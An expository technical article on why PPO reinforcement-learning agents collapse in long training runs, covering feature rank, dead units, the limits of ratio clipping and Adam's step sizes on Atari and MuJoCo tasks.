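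The first three measures are relative, so they ignore the overall size of the features. The absolute rank, which its inventors also called "feature rank", falls to zero when all the features converge to zero. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes this as an advantage because an absolute threshold cleanly captures such a collapse.

Moalla and colleagues tracked all four rank measures and PyTorch's built-in rank function. Within a run, the measures tended to rise and fall together, with average correlations between 0.51 and 0.99. A falling rank therefore usually shows up under any of these definitions, but rank values from different studies can't be compared unless the studies use the same definition.

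### From growing pre-activations to a falling score

Moalla and colleagues found that the actor's pre-activation norm grew in every Atari game and MuJoCo task they tried. On Phoenix, it rose throughout training, and rose faster with more epochs.

Some ReLU units also died, meaning that their pre-activations were negative for every state in the rollout. A dead unit has zero slope, so its weights receive no gradient and stop updating. It can revive only if changes in earlier layers or new states make its pre-activation positive again. In the runs with the worst representations, more than 510 of the 512 units were dead, though no run on QBert or Gravitar lost that many.

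The actor's feature rank fell in five of the six Atari games, all except QBert. It also fell in all four MuJoCo settings with ReLU and three of the four with tanh. In the Atari runs that collapsed, the rank was in single digits by the time the score fell.

Moalla and colleagues suggest that this threshold may be related to the number of actions, which is eight or more in these games. This fits how the policy's final layer works, since it gives each action a score, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A policy over eight actions can therefore vary in seven independent ways. Because the final layer is linear, features of rank three let the policy vary in at most three. The agent can still respond to the screen, but it can't adjust its eight probabilities freely.

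Capacity loss rose during training and jumped around the time the rank collapsed. PPO rescales the advantages to average zero, so its objective starts each round near zero and rises as the actor fits the rollout. Near the collapse, the objective rose less and less, so each round did less to repair the policy.

Moalla and colleagues recorded capacity loss only 41 times per run, or once every 2.5 million frames, and smoothing blurs the timing of sudden drops in the other curves. The norm clearly began to grow long before the collapse, but the measurements are too coarse to establish whether capacity loss jumped a million frames before the score fell or a million frames after.

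### A policy that ignores the screen

When every feature is zero, the weights of the final layer have nothing to multiply. The score of each action is then just the bias bₐ of its output unit, and the policy becomes

π(a|s) = exp(bₐ) / (exp(b₁) + exp(b₂) + …).

The state s doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the agent has the same action probabilities whatever is on the screen. With three actions and biases of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the probabilities would be 37%, 33% and 30%. Moalla and colleagues found such near-uniform distributions in the collapsed Atari agents.

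The entropy of a collapsed Atari agent's policy is close to its maximum, which for eight actions is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. In a more familiar failure, the policy becomes almost deterministic too early and stops trying alternatives, so its entropy is close to zero. An engineer who monitors only the average entropy could therefore mistake the collapse for healthy exploration. To tell them apart, Moalla and colleagues also measured how much the action probabilities varied from state to state. This variance was zero in the collapsed agents, whereas a healthy exploring agent can have high entropy and different probabilities in different states.

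The high entropy also helps explain why further training doesn't improve the agent. An almost deterministic agent may fail to improve because it never sees the results of better actions, but a near-uniform agent keeps trying every action, so its rollouts still contain evidence about which ones work. Moalla and colleagues concluded that such an agent has lost the ability to learn from this evidence, and the rise in capacity loss supports their conclusion.

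The gradient for each weight in the final layer is proportional to a feature, so it is zero when all the features are zero. Dead units also pass no gradient back to the layers below. Only the output biases can still learn, and they can only make an action more or less likely in every state at once. PPO's entropy bonus on Atari doesn't help, because it rewards a uniform policy.

The end state is less consistent on MuJoCo, where actions are continuous and the variation between states could either vanish or explode. In the tanh networks, the PPO objective also fell far below zero after the collapse instead of settling near zero. The uniform policy therefore describes collapse on Atari, where the agent chooses from a list of actions.

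### The critic and the case of Gravitar

In the collapse experiments, the actor and critic were separate networks, so the critic could harm the actor only by supplying bad advantage estimates. If the critic had failed first, its rank should have fallen first. But on Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the actor collapsed, and in most of the other environments it fell substantially only after the agent had begun to play badly.

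A falling score can lower the critic's rank. An agent that plays almost at random earns few rewards, so the returns the critic must predict become similar in every state. A network can predict nearly constant returns without distinguishing between states.

On Gravitar, by contrast, the critic's rank collapsed before the actor's. Rewards in this game are rare from the beginning, so the critic's targets vary little from the start, whereas a Phoenix critic's do so only after a collapse. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* reports the same tendency in other deep reinforcement learning agents on Atari, whose feature rank was higher in games with frequent rewards. A weak critic can do more damage when it shares layers with the actor, as in OpenAI's Atari code.

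The critic's capacity loss also rose during training, but it is a poor warning sign of collapse. On Phoenix, it ended higher for critics whose agents did not collapse than for those whose agents did. Moalla and colleagues advise considering the agent's performance when comparing capacity losses. A critic that has learned to predict a skilled agent's returns is probably further from a random network than one whose agent collapsed early.

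### Dormant units in the ant

Dohare and colleagues made similar measurements in the constant-friction ant experiment of *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. The policy and value networks each had two hidden layers of 256 units. Over 50 million steps, most of the units became dormant, the stable rank fell markedly, and the average weight magnitude grew steadily.

Large weights can slow learning even if no unit dies. Dohare and colleagues link them to a poorly conditioned loss, which is much steeper in some directions than in others. A learning rate small enough for the steep directions makes slow progress along the shallow ones. Dohare and colleagues call low rank "not necessarily a problem", because gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions. In their view it becomes a handicap when the network must learn something new and most of its units carry almost no information.

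An agent whose score falls on MuJoCo's Ant task has forgotten a good policy, and an agent that can't relearn it has lost plasticity. Dormant units and low-rank representations explain the loss of plasticity more directly than the forgetting. A network with few working units learns slowly, but slow learning alone would not make it lose a gait that already works.

One treatment in the experiment combined a mild penalty on large weights with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the least-used units. The treated agents had few dormant units, a high stable rank and weights of nearly constant size, and their scores improved throughout the 50 million steps. Because all three measurements improved together, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

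### Cause or symptom

Rank fell without a collapse in at least two of the Atari games. Moalla and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim, saying that the link between representation and performance "primarily holds around the collapse regime". They still recommend acting early, because the representation deteriorates gradually before it fails.

Even an extreme loss of units can be harmless if the task is simple. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a PPO agent learned Pong with convolutional layers that kept their random starting weights. After 200 million steps it played at expert level with only three active hidden units, reaching a maximum score of 19.2. Two mainly distinguished between moving up, moving down and staying still, and the third mainly estimated the value of the state for the critic. Disabling the third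 cut the score from 19.4 to 7.4.

The number three is consistent with how many dimensions the policy and critic need. A policy over three effective actions can vary along two independent dimensions, and the critic, which shared these units, needs at least one more. Phoenix offers more actions and probably needs a richer representation. The Pong result comes from one seed, and because the convolutional layers were frozen, the inputs to the hidden layer could change only when the agent saw different screens. The result rules out a universal threshold for dead units, but each game could still have its own.

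Dead units also seem less important once the size of the weights is taken into account. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO on small mazes for ten rounds, changing the mazes or shuffling the pixels between rounds, and compared many proposed remedies. The number of dead units and the size of the weights both correlated with the loss of reward. In a regression on five measurements, weight size still predicted performance on the training mazes, but the number of dead units did not. On unseen mazes, only the number of dead units remained predictive. Juliani and Ash suggest that the underlying problem may be weights moving away from their starting values, but note that correlations can't establish this.

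### When the measurements disagree

Dead units and low rank do not always appear together, which suggests they are not two signs of the same damage. *PRIME* (2026), a study of drones that provide emergency communications, used a multi-agent version of PPO on a task that stayed the same. About 40–45% of the units became dormant under ordinary training, compared with 10–18% with the study's own remedy. Yet the ordinary networks had the higher effective rank, at 9–10 compared with about 7. The study's explanation is that noisy outputs from dormant units inflate the rank without improving the policy.

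In the drone experiments, a simplified version of the remedy kept the dormant fraction at the same 10–18%, but the agent's score still dropped abruptly after about 2.5 million steps. Low dormancy was therefore not enough to keep the agent working, even on an unchanging task.

McCutcheon and colleagues found a similar split on an ant task whose floor friction changes every 20 million steps. They trained 15 seeds of each method for 400 million steps. With ordinary PPO, the share of dormant units rose steadily, then faster after about 200–300 million steps, just as the score declined. Continual backpropagation kept the share almost flat, but more than 40% of its runs still collapsed, where a collapse is a lasting drop of at least 4,000 points. They blame the method's resets, which change some weights abruptly. Continual backpropagation may therefore replace one cause of collapse with another,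 so the result doesn't rule out dormancy as a cause in ordinary PPO.

Activation functions complicate the comparison further. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), which covers tasks that change during training, the share of dormant units in PPO rose in every setting with ReLU, but there were almost none on HalfCheetah, where the networks used tanh. HalfCheetah is also among the tasks on which PPO collapses, so a collapse on MuJoCo need not involve dormant units. Tanh units can instead saturate, with outputs stuck near −1 or 1 and gradients close to zero.

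The same study describes a harmless cause of dormancy. On MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, many units were silent from the start because a random policy barely moves the car, so the network sees almost the same input all the time.

### The data can change the measurements

The MountainCar example points to a weakness in the Atari evidence. Except for capacity loss, Moalla and colleagues measured everything on the states that the current policy visited. An agent that begins to play badly may lose its lives early and see only the opening screens. Its feature rank can then fall even if its weights have not changed, because the features of similar states span fewer independent directions.

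*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) reports that feature rank rose consistently when agents collected data from more copies of the environment at once, and attributes the rise to more varied data. Data variety can't explain the whole collapse on Atari, because a layer with more than 510 dead units is badly damaged even if the states are monotonous, and capacity loss also jumps on a separate set of states. But it could explain some of the earlier decline in rank, which is the part that looks most like a warning.

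*Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) contains similarly ambiguous results from larger experiments. The researchers trained PPO for two billion steps on Kinetix, a collection of generated physics puzzles, while another program chose which puzzles came next. On the most complex puzzles, the weights grew most, the effective rank fell most sharply and performance was worst. But an agent trained on puzzles chosen according to its own progress scored higher than one given random puzzles, even with features that were more alike. The researchers caution that such associations do not establish causality. Capping the size of the weights improved performance, most of all on the complex puzzles, but they do not conclude that weight growth directly caused the decline.

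In continuous control, action noise is a competing explanation for the collapse. On the ant task with changing friction, Grieco and colleagues gave ordinary PPO the same schedule of action noise that a weight penalty had produced, and performance improved about as much as it had with the penalty. Low rank and dormant units may therefore be symptoms of the collapse on that task rather than causes. The finding doesn't carry over to Atari, where the policy has no action-noise parameter (sigma).

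### Experiments that could separate them

Measuring rank and dead units on a fixed set of states, saved from a period of good play, would remove the effect of a changing policy. If the rank on those states still fell before the score did, the network would have changed first. That would not prove that the loss of rank caused the drop in score, because overly large updates, for example, could damage the representation early and the policy later.

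A stronger test would repair only the dead units. A researcher could save a checkpoint of a Phoenix agent a few million frames before its collapse and make two copies. In one copy, each dead unit would get new random input weights and output weights of zero. The unit contributed nothing before the change and would still contribute nothing right after it, so the repaired agent would start with exactly the same policy. If the repaired agent kept its score over many seeds while the untouched copies collapsed, dead units would be part of the cause, but if both collapsed on the same schedule, dead units would be a symptom.

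A researcher could also run the opposite test by restricting a healthy agent's features to their three or five strongest directions during training and checking whether the agent collapses at the rank where other agents do. If it kept playing well, low rank alone could not explain the other agents' collapse.

A third design would test whether worn-out weights or bad updates cause the collapse. A new network could learn to imitate the agent just before its collapse, and PPO could then continue training it. If the new network lasted about as long as an agent trained from scratch, the cause would be the state that the old weights had accumulated. If it failed as quickly as the original, the cause would more likely be the data or the updates. Beukman and colleagues ran a related test on agents that had reached a plateau. The agents began to improve again as soon as the policy changed less between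 rollouts, so their networks could still learn. A collapsed Atari agent with every feature at zero would probably not recover this way, but an agent saved just before its collapse might.

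## Why clipping does not stop the collapse

Clipping should protect an agent whose network is deteriorating. If one round of updates can't move the policy far from the one that collected the data, a good policy should turn bad slowly, and each new rollout should give PPO a chance to repair the damage. In one such round that Schulman and colleagues reported on a continuous-control task, the updated policy had a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical) of about 0.02 from the old one, and the clipped objective peaked at that point.

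Moalla and colleagues found that probability ratios went far outside the clipping limits around the time their Atari agents collapsed. They argue that clipping depends on the network's internal representation and stops working when that representation becomes poor.

### Clipping works on one sample at a time

The gradient of the clipped objective is the average of the per-sample gradients. A sample's gradient becomes zero once its probability ratio rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative.

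Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved in *KLip-PPO* that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty with a separate strength for each sample. That strength is zero except for samples past their limit, where the penalty only cancels the sample's own gradient and so never pulls its ratio back. The two versions produced indistinguishable learning curves on five MuJoCo tasks.

Suppose that sample t is past its limit. After a gradient step of size β on a minibatch of N samples, its ratio still changes by about

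Δrₜ ≈ (β / N) × Σᵤ Âᵤ (∇rₜ · ∇rᵤ),

where the sum runs over the samples u that still have a gradient. The vector ∇r lists how strongly a ratio responds to each weight in the network. The dot product of two such vectors is large when both ratios depend on the same weights. PPO relies on these products being close to zero on average, so that a ratio stays put once its own gradient has vanished.

### Two states that share one feature

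Moalla and colleagues constructed a toy case in which this assumption fails completely. A network has one working feature φ and chooses between two actions, a₁ and a₂. Its final layer has one weight for each action, and only the difference g between the two weights affects the policy:

π(a₁|s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g × φ(s))).

The rollout contains two states, x and y. The agent chose a₁ in both, with an advantage of +1 each time. Let φ(x) = 1, φ(y) = 3 and ε = 0.1. At the start g = 0, so a₁ has probability 0.5 in both states. Clipping should stop each ratio at 1.1, where a₁ has probability 0.55. PPO alternates between small gradient steps on x and on y, and every step raises g.

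| g | Probability of a₁ in x | Ratio in x | Probability of a₁ in y | Ratio in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.067 | 0.517 | 1.03 | 0.550 | 1.10 |
| 0.134 | 0.533 | 1.07 | 0.599 | 1.20 |
| 0.201 | 0.550 | 1.10 | 0.646 | 1.29 |

The ratio in y reaches its limit of 1.1 first, and steps on y then have no effect. But the ratio in x is only 1.03 at that point, so steps on x keep raising g until that ratio also reaches 1.1. By then the ratio in y is 1.29, a change almost three times the permitted 0.1. With φ(y) = 10 it would reach 1.76. If both advantages were −1, the ratio in y would fall to 0.71 by the time the ratio in x reached its lower limit of 0.9.

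Moalla and colleagues simulated the case with a learning rate of 1.5, which adds a second source of overshoot. With the feature values above, a single step on x at that rate would raise its ratio from 1 to 1.64. The table uses small steps, so it shows only the effect of the shared feature.

When features have opposite signs, the updates undo each other. If φ(y) = −1, a step on x raises g, which lowers the probability of a₁ in y, and a step on y lowers g, which lowers the probability of a₁ in x. Both ratios stay near 1, although a₁ has a positive advantage in both states. The network can't do better, because no value of g puts both probabilities above 0.5. If φ(y) = −3, the gradient from y is stronger, so the ratio settles near 1.10 in y and near 0.97 in x. The probability of a₁ in x therefore falls despite its positive advantage.

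### Why low rank makes this the general case

In a real network, the final layer has one weight for every pair of feature and action. For two samples, the dot product of their gradients with respect to these weights is proportional to φ(x) · φ(y), the dot product of their feature vectors. ReLU outputs are never negative, so φ(x) · φ(y) is zero only if no unit is active in both states. A healthy layer of 512 units can make this product zero by activating different units for each state, but a layer with 510 dead units has only two left to represent every state in the game.

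Feature rank leads to the same conclusion. If feature vectors pointed in random directions within k dimensions, the cosine between two of them would typically have size 1/√k, which is 0.10 at rank 100 and 0.58 at rank 3. At rank 1, all feature vectors lie on a single line, and the toy case applies exactly.

Features can have opposite signs in the tanh networks used on MuJoCo but not in the ReLU networks used on Atari. On Atari, updates cancel when two states share active units but the same action has a positive advantage in one state and a negative advantage in the other.

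The toy case holds the features fixed, but in training the lower layers also change, which moves the features of every state. The toy case shows that a poor representation is enough to make clipping fail, but we can't use it to predict how large the violations will be in a full network.

### The theorem of Wang and colleagues

A more general result came earlier. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, considered a sample whose ratio is already past its limit, and one plain gradient step on the whole clipped objective L. They proved that if

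(∇L · ∇rₜ) × Âₜ > 0,

then every sufficiently small step leaves the ratio further from 1 than before. The proof takes one line of calculus. ∇L · ∇rₜ is the rate at which the ratio changes along the step. When the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1 + ε, a positive rate carries it higher, and the negative case mirrors this.

The condition requires the other samples' gradients to align with the direction in which this ratio has already moved. The theorem assumes this alignment and doesn't establish how often it occurs or how far the ratio will move. Over one million samples, Wang and colleagues found that the condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. Although the upper clipping limit was 1.2, ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task. They suggested that similar gradients in different samples, optimisation tricks and momentum could be responsible.

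Moalla and colleagues reply that there is no evidence that these factors align gradients, or that alignment occurs in practice. The count is some evidence that it occurs, but only weak evidence that it occurs systematically. Two unrelated gradients have a positive dot product half the time, so if the percentages refer to samples past their limit, the condition held less often than chance would predict. Moalla and colleagues propose a systematic cause. In their account, a collapsing representation aligns the gradients, so the violations become regular.

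Even if every ratio stayed within its limits, that would not guarantee a trust region, because each ratio covers only the action the agent sampled. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the agent samples the first, and an update changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01. The ratio for the sampled action is 1, but the KL divergence is 0.82, about forty times the value that Schulman and colleagues reported. Wang and colleagues proved that with three or more actions, or with a Gaussian policy, the divergence can be infinite while the sampled action's ratio is within its limits.

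The ratio can also become large under an explicit limit on KL divergence. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) compared several methods on simulated control tasks. Trust region policy optimisation, which constrains the divergence directly, often produced the largest spikes in the ratio, while PPO kept the highest 1% of ratios closer to the range of 1 to 2 on most tasks. A large ratio is therefore an imperfect sign that the policy as a whole has moved too far.

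### Ratios measured near the collapse

Moalla and colleagues tracked the average of all ratios below 1 − ε, which is 0.9 on Atari. In individual runs on NameThisGame, this average fell far below 0.9 around the time the representation collapsed.

On Phoenix, they compared the same average with the network's representation. They divided each of the 15 runs into windows of about one million frames and kept the 20 windows with the lowest average ratios, which gave up to 300 points. They found no significant correlation between the ratios and the representation where feature rank was high and the pre-activation norm was low, but the ratios were clearly lower where nearly all units were dead or the rank was very low.

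This way of choosing windows shows how extreme the ratios became, but not how common extreme ratios were. The average also leaves out every ratio inside the limits, so one extreme sample in a rollout of 1,024 can produce the same value as several hundred. Low rank does not always come with violations. In the QBert run that failed at the start of training, the rank was trivial but the ratios stayed close to the limits. The toy case explains how an update for one state affects others, but this effect is small when the network barely changes.

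The violations were much larger on MuJoCo. Before a collapse, ratios went towards infinity and zero, and Moalla and colleagues had to limit them to between 10⁻¹² and 10¹² to plot them. On Atari, a ratio can't exceed one divided by the old probability, so a probability of 0.25 can at most quadruple. A Gaussian density has no such limit. Grieco and colleagues proved that under mild conditions the gradients of the clipped objective grow without bound as action noise shrinks.

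The clipped objective can rise only slightly in each round. If every probability ratio in a rollout reached its clipping limit in the direction that raises the objective, its value would rise from 0 to ε times the mean absolute advantage. This is about 0.08 at ε = 0.1 for normalized advantages that follow a normal distribution. In the NameThisGame runs, the objective after the last minibatch of each round sank towards 0 around the collapse, so PPO could hardly improve the policy and the score did not recover.

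PPO's clipped objective can also become very negative, as it does for the collapsed tanh networks on MuJoCo, because the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms has no lower bound. For example, a sample with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 100 contributes −100.

### Changing the clipping range

If overshoot determined when an agent collapses, a smaller ε should delay the collapse. In the toy case, the ratio in y reaches 1.15 at ε = 0.05, 1.29 at 0.1 and 1.54 at 0.2. The change in the ratio is always close to three times the permitted change, so halving ε roughly halves the overshoot.

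The sweep over ε that Moalla and colleagues ran showed no such pattern. As ε rose, the time of collapse moved back and forth.

The sweep is evidence against overshoot alone determining when collapse occurs, but overshoot may still contribute. Changing ε also changes how much the agent can learn from each rollout, so two opposing effects could produce an irregular order of collapse times. Chance could too, since these experiments usually had five seeds per setting. The sweep gives no reason to expect that a smaller ε will prevent collapse in a long run.

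### Cause or by-product

A collapsed Atari policy barely changes from one rollout to the next, so its ratios lie inside the clipping limits. On MuJoCo, the ratios diverged before the collapse. These measurements do not fit the explanation that a collapsed network produces the extreme ratios, though ratio violations might still result from the collapse in some other way and play no part in causing it.

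A failing representation could still cause the violations and the fall in score separately. The Atari measurements can't rule this out, because windows of a million frames are too wide to show which came first.

Agents can also perform well when individual ratios fall far outside the clipping limits. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports ratios from about 0.007 to 4.5 on the MuJoCo task Ant at ε = 0.1, the setting that performed best. The range widened with more epochs. The ratio is a product over Ant's eight joints, so a factor of about 0.54 per joint is enough to give 0.007. These figures are extremes, while Moalla and colleagues plotted averages, so the two aren't directly comparable.

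Strictly enforcing the ratio limit might not have prevented the collapse of the Atari agents either. Suppose an agent picks the right one of eight actions 90% of the time and then collapses to a uniform policy, which picks it 12.5% of the time. Even if no ratio fell below 0.9 in any single rollout, the decline could happen in 19 rollouts. That is about 58,000 frames, less than 0.1% of a 100-million-frame run, and would look instantaneous on a plot of the whole run. A ratio limit controls how fast a policy changes, whether the change is good or bad. PPO could correct the error during those 19 rollouts only if the network could still learn from them.

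Moalla and colleagues propose a loop in which a poor representation weakens clipping, and the resulting oversized updates damage the representation further. The toy case and the theorem support the first half of the loop. The evidence for the second half comes from the timing of events and from remedies, such as a penalty on feature change, that improved the representation and the ratios together. A cleaner test would strictly enforce the clipping limits on Phoenix, change nothing else, and continue training past the usual time of collapse.

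### Reshaped trust regions

Several methods replace the flat part of the clipped objective with a slope that pulls the ratio back. In the version Wang and colleagues called rollback, the objective falls with slope α once a ratio passes its limit. In the toy case with feature values 1 and 3, any α above about 0.34 would hold the ratio in y at 1.10. However, the ratio in x would stop at 1.03, so the policy would learn less in x from the rollout.

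In *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) penalised each ratio's distance from a target near 1 + ε or 1 − ε, equally strongly on both sides. Over five seeds, their method kept ratios steadier than PPO did, most visibly on Hopper and the Atari game Asterix, where it also scored higher (3,505 against 2,498 on Hopper, and 11,248 against 9,472 on Asterix). Scores on Breakout, Pong and Boxing were about the same. They did not test for collapse in long runs, so the comparison supports a link between steady ratios and good scores but gives little evidence about whether those scores would last.

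In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a PPO agent collapsed when it moved from one level of StarPilot to the next. Neither a wider clipping range nor one that widened gradually prevented the collapse. Randomly perturbing the weights to restore the network's capacity also failed. Liu and colleagues then tested KL penalties on Procgen with three fixed coefficients and one that decayed linearly from 0.1, and PPO collapsed with all four.

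Two other penalties did help on the same kind of task: the inverse KL divergence, which swaps the old and new policies, and the χ² penalty, ½(r − 1)². The shape of the penalty may therefore matter. An ordinary KL penalty rises steeply as the ratio r approaches zero but slowly as r grows, while the χ² penalty does the opposite. The experiments don't show whether this difference explains the results.

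Liu and colleagues' penalty is ½(1 − exp(−(r − 1)²)). It pulls the ratio r towards 1 most strongly when r is about 1.7 and hardly at all when r is 3, because they wanted to let the policy make large changes when the advantages consistently favour such changes. If interference between states had pushed a ratio that far, the penalty would do little to bring it back.

The Procgen levels changed during training, so those failures are only indirect evidence about collapse on a fixed task. Liu and colleagues also trained agents for one billion steps, with a constant learning rate, on Craftax, a Minecraft-like game that does not change during training. Widening the clipping range reduced PPO's performance, but with the new penalty it only slowed learning. Training with the penalty also stayed stable when they raised the number of epochs from 4 to 12, the change that hastened collapse on Atari. However,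 these networks used layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer and may have protected the agents by itself.

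## Adam's step size when gradients change

Clipping limits the gradient, but Adam, PPO's standard optimiser, can still take steps several times larger than its learning rate when gradients suddenly grow. In a 2023 workshop paper, Dohare, Lan and Mahmood attributed the collapse to these large steps and proposed changing one of Adam's settings. In later experiments, the change reduced the damage on MuJoCo but did not prevent collapse there or on Atari.

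### Two running averages

For each weight w with gradient g, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the weight by

Δw = −α × m̂ / (√v̂ + κ),

where α is the learning rate and κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (Papers usually call this constant ε, the letter used here for the clipping range.) Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training. Adam corrects this with m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ), where t counts the steps since training began. After several thousand steps, both corrections are so close to 1 that they no longer matter.

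The decay rates β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old gradients fade from each average. At the standard values of 0.9 and 0.999, the influence of a gradient halves about every 7 steps on m and every 693 steps on v. PPO takes 16 gradient steps per rollout on Atari, so m mostly reflects the current rollout while v averages over dozens of rollouts. On MuJoCo, with 320 steps per rollout, the influence of a gradient on v halves in about two rollouts.

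Dividing by √v makes the step almost independent of the gradient's size. A steady gradient produces a step of about α whether its value is 0.001 or 1,000. When the gradient's direction varies between minibatches, m shrinks but v does not, so a gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 produces steps of about 0.05α.

The running average m also keeps the weights moving after clipping has removed the gradient. Suppose a weight in the actor has been moving by α per step when every sample reaches its clipping limit and the gradient falls to zero. Adam keeps moving the weight by about 0.9α, 0.81α, 0.73α and so on, for a total of about 9α. Wang and colleagues suggested momentum as one reason why ratios exceed their limits.

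### A sudden jump in gradient size

Adam's average of the gradient, m, reacts to change much faster than its average of the squared gradient, v. Suppose a weight has had a gradient of 1 for a long time, and the gradient then jumps to 1,000 and stays there. After one step, m is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9 and v is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1,001. Since √v is 31.6, the step is about 3.2α. After twelve steps, m has reached 718, which is 72% of the new gradient, but √v has reached only 109, or 11%. The step peaks at this point, at about 6.6α.

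Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derived the general formula. If the gradient grows by a factor of k late in training, the size of the nth step after the jump, in units of α, is

[β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)] / √[β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ)].

The table applies the formula to four jumps. The last column shows the first step when both decay rates are 0.9.

| Growth in the gradient | First step, standard rates | Largest step, standard rates | 1,000th step, standard rates | First step, both rates 0.9 |
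|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 times | 1.03α | 1.27α (step 41) | 1.08α | 1.00α |
| 2 times | 1.10α | 1.88α (step 35) | 1.18α | 0.96α |
| 10 times | 1.81α | 5.20α (step 17) | 1.25α | 0.58α |
| Very large | 3.16α | 6.57α (step 12) | 1.26α | 0.32α |

After a very large jump in its gradient, a weight moves by about 94α over the 16 gradient steps of one Atari rollout, where α is the learning rate. With a steady gradient, it would move by 16α. Only the ratio of the new gradient to the old one matters, so a jump from 0.001 to 0.01 has the same effect as a jump from 1 to 10. Adam can therefore make a large change to the weights while the gradient is still small.

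A lasting jump is close to the worst case. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no sequence of gradients late in training can produce a step larger than

α(1 − β₁) / √[(1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)] ≈ 7.3α

with the standard rates.

With equal decay rates, a step can never exceed α, because both averages give the same weight to each past gradient, and an average can't be larger in size than the square root of the average square. For example, the average of 3 and 5 is 4, while the square root of their average square is 4.12. The limit holds for any sequence of gradients, including one with many jumps. However, the steps are too small just after a jump, as the last column shows.

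### Why a new rollout changes the gradients

*Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) describes PPO as solving a stationary problem within each rollout and a new one when the next rollout arrives. The data and the critic's targets change between rollouts, and the gradient of the clipped objective also jumps. Late in the updates on one rollout, samples past their clipping limits contribute no gradient to this objective, but every sample contributes when updates on the next rollout start.

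Ellis and colleagues measured the effect by training PPO with eight seeds for 250 million steps on Craftax-Classic, a simplified Minecraft-like game. They averaged the gradient norm at each point in a round over all rollouts. With ordinary Adam, the norm grew by about 29% just after a new rollout arrived, peaked early and then fell below its starting level. According to the formula, a lasting 29% jump would raise the step to at most 1.27α, far below the 6.6α of the extreme case.

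Jumps that recur in every rollout are also less dangerous than a single jump, because v already includes the earlier ones. If a weight's gradient were 10 on the first of every 16 steps and 1 on the others, √v would settle at about 2.7 and the largest step would be about 0.8α. Adam takes large steps only when gradients are unusual compared with those of the last several hundred steps. An agent could meet such gradients when it reaches a part of a game it has never seen, or in continuous control when its action noise becomes small.

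An average over thousands of rollouts would hide such rare events. The length of the whole gradient can also hide jumps in the gradients of individual weights, which matter because Adam scales each weight's step separately. The 29% figure therefore shows that routine jumps are mild but does not rule out occasional large ones.

Two details of the standard PPO code already limit the damage. First, the code sets κ to 10⁻⁵ instead of the 10⁻⁸ usual in supervised learning. If a gradient grows from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, the larger constant dominates the denominator and keeps every step below about 0.81α. With 10⁻⁸, the peak would be 5.2α. The larger constant makes almost no difference when a gradient grows from 0.001 to 0.01. *Adapt or Forget* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a larger constant can stabilise Adam when its objective keeps changing. Second, the code caps the gradient's length at 0.5.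 If the length rises from 0.1 to 2, Adam receives a fivefold jump instead of a twentyfold one.

### Equal decay rates on MuJoCo

Dohare, Lan and Mahmood (2023) studied PPO in runs longer than its settings were tuned for, and proposed setting β₁ equal to β₂ to avoid collapse. Their central claim, repeated in *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), is that non-stationary data can make Adam change weights suddenly and substantially even when the gradient is small.

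*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* confirmed that PPO's performance falls with the default settings, as the 2023 paper had suggested. Over 30 runs per task, scores dropped gradually on several MuJoCo tasks, though the published curves leave out the tasks where no collapse occurred. The KL divergence between the policies before and after each round of updates grew during training even as the learning rate α fell, and returned to zero only when α did. Oversized Adam steps could produce this pattern, but so could shrinking action noise, because the same change in the mean gives a larger divergence when the Gaussian is narrower.

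*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, the ant study, is the most thorough test of equal rates. It compared standard Adam with "tuned Adam", in which both rates are 0.99. To see whether the mechanism occurred in practice, it recorded the largest total weight change in any single update cycle within each million steps. Standard Adam repeatedly made very large changes, while tuned Adam's largest changes were substantially smaller. These maximums complement the averages from Craftax-Classic by capturing rare extremes. They don't show whether the extremes came just before the falls in score, which would require matching the two within individual runs.

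When the friction changed every two million steps, PPO with tuned Adam scored much better than standard PPO over 100 runs. From the third change on, though, it still did much worse after each one. The study reports much the same results with constant friction, which is the relevant case here. Tuned Adam removed most of the largest updates, but the weights still grew steadily, as they did under standard Adam.

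Dohare and colleagues also trained agents on Hopper and Walker for up to 100 million steps, and standard PPO's performance dropped substantially there too. In all these experiments, every method except standard PPO set both of Adam's decay rates to 0.99. The successful combination of continual backpropagation and a weight penalty therefore also used tuned Adam, so comparing it with standard PPO measures the effect of all three changes together. PPO with tuned Adam is the fair baseline for measuring the effect of the other two.

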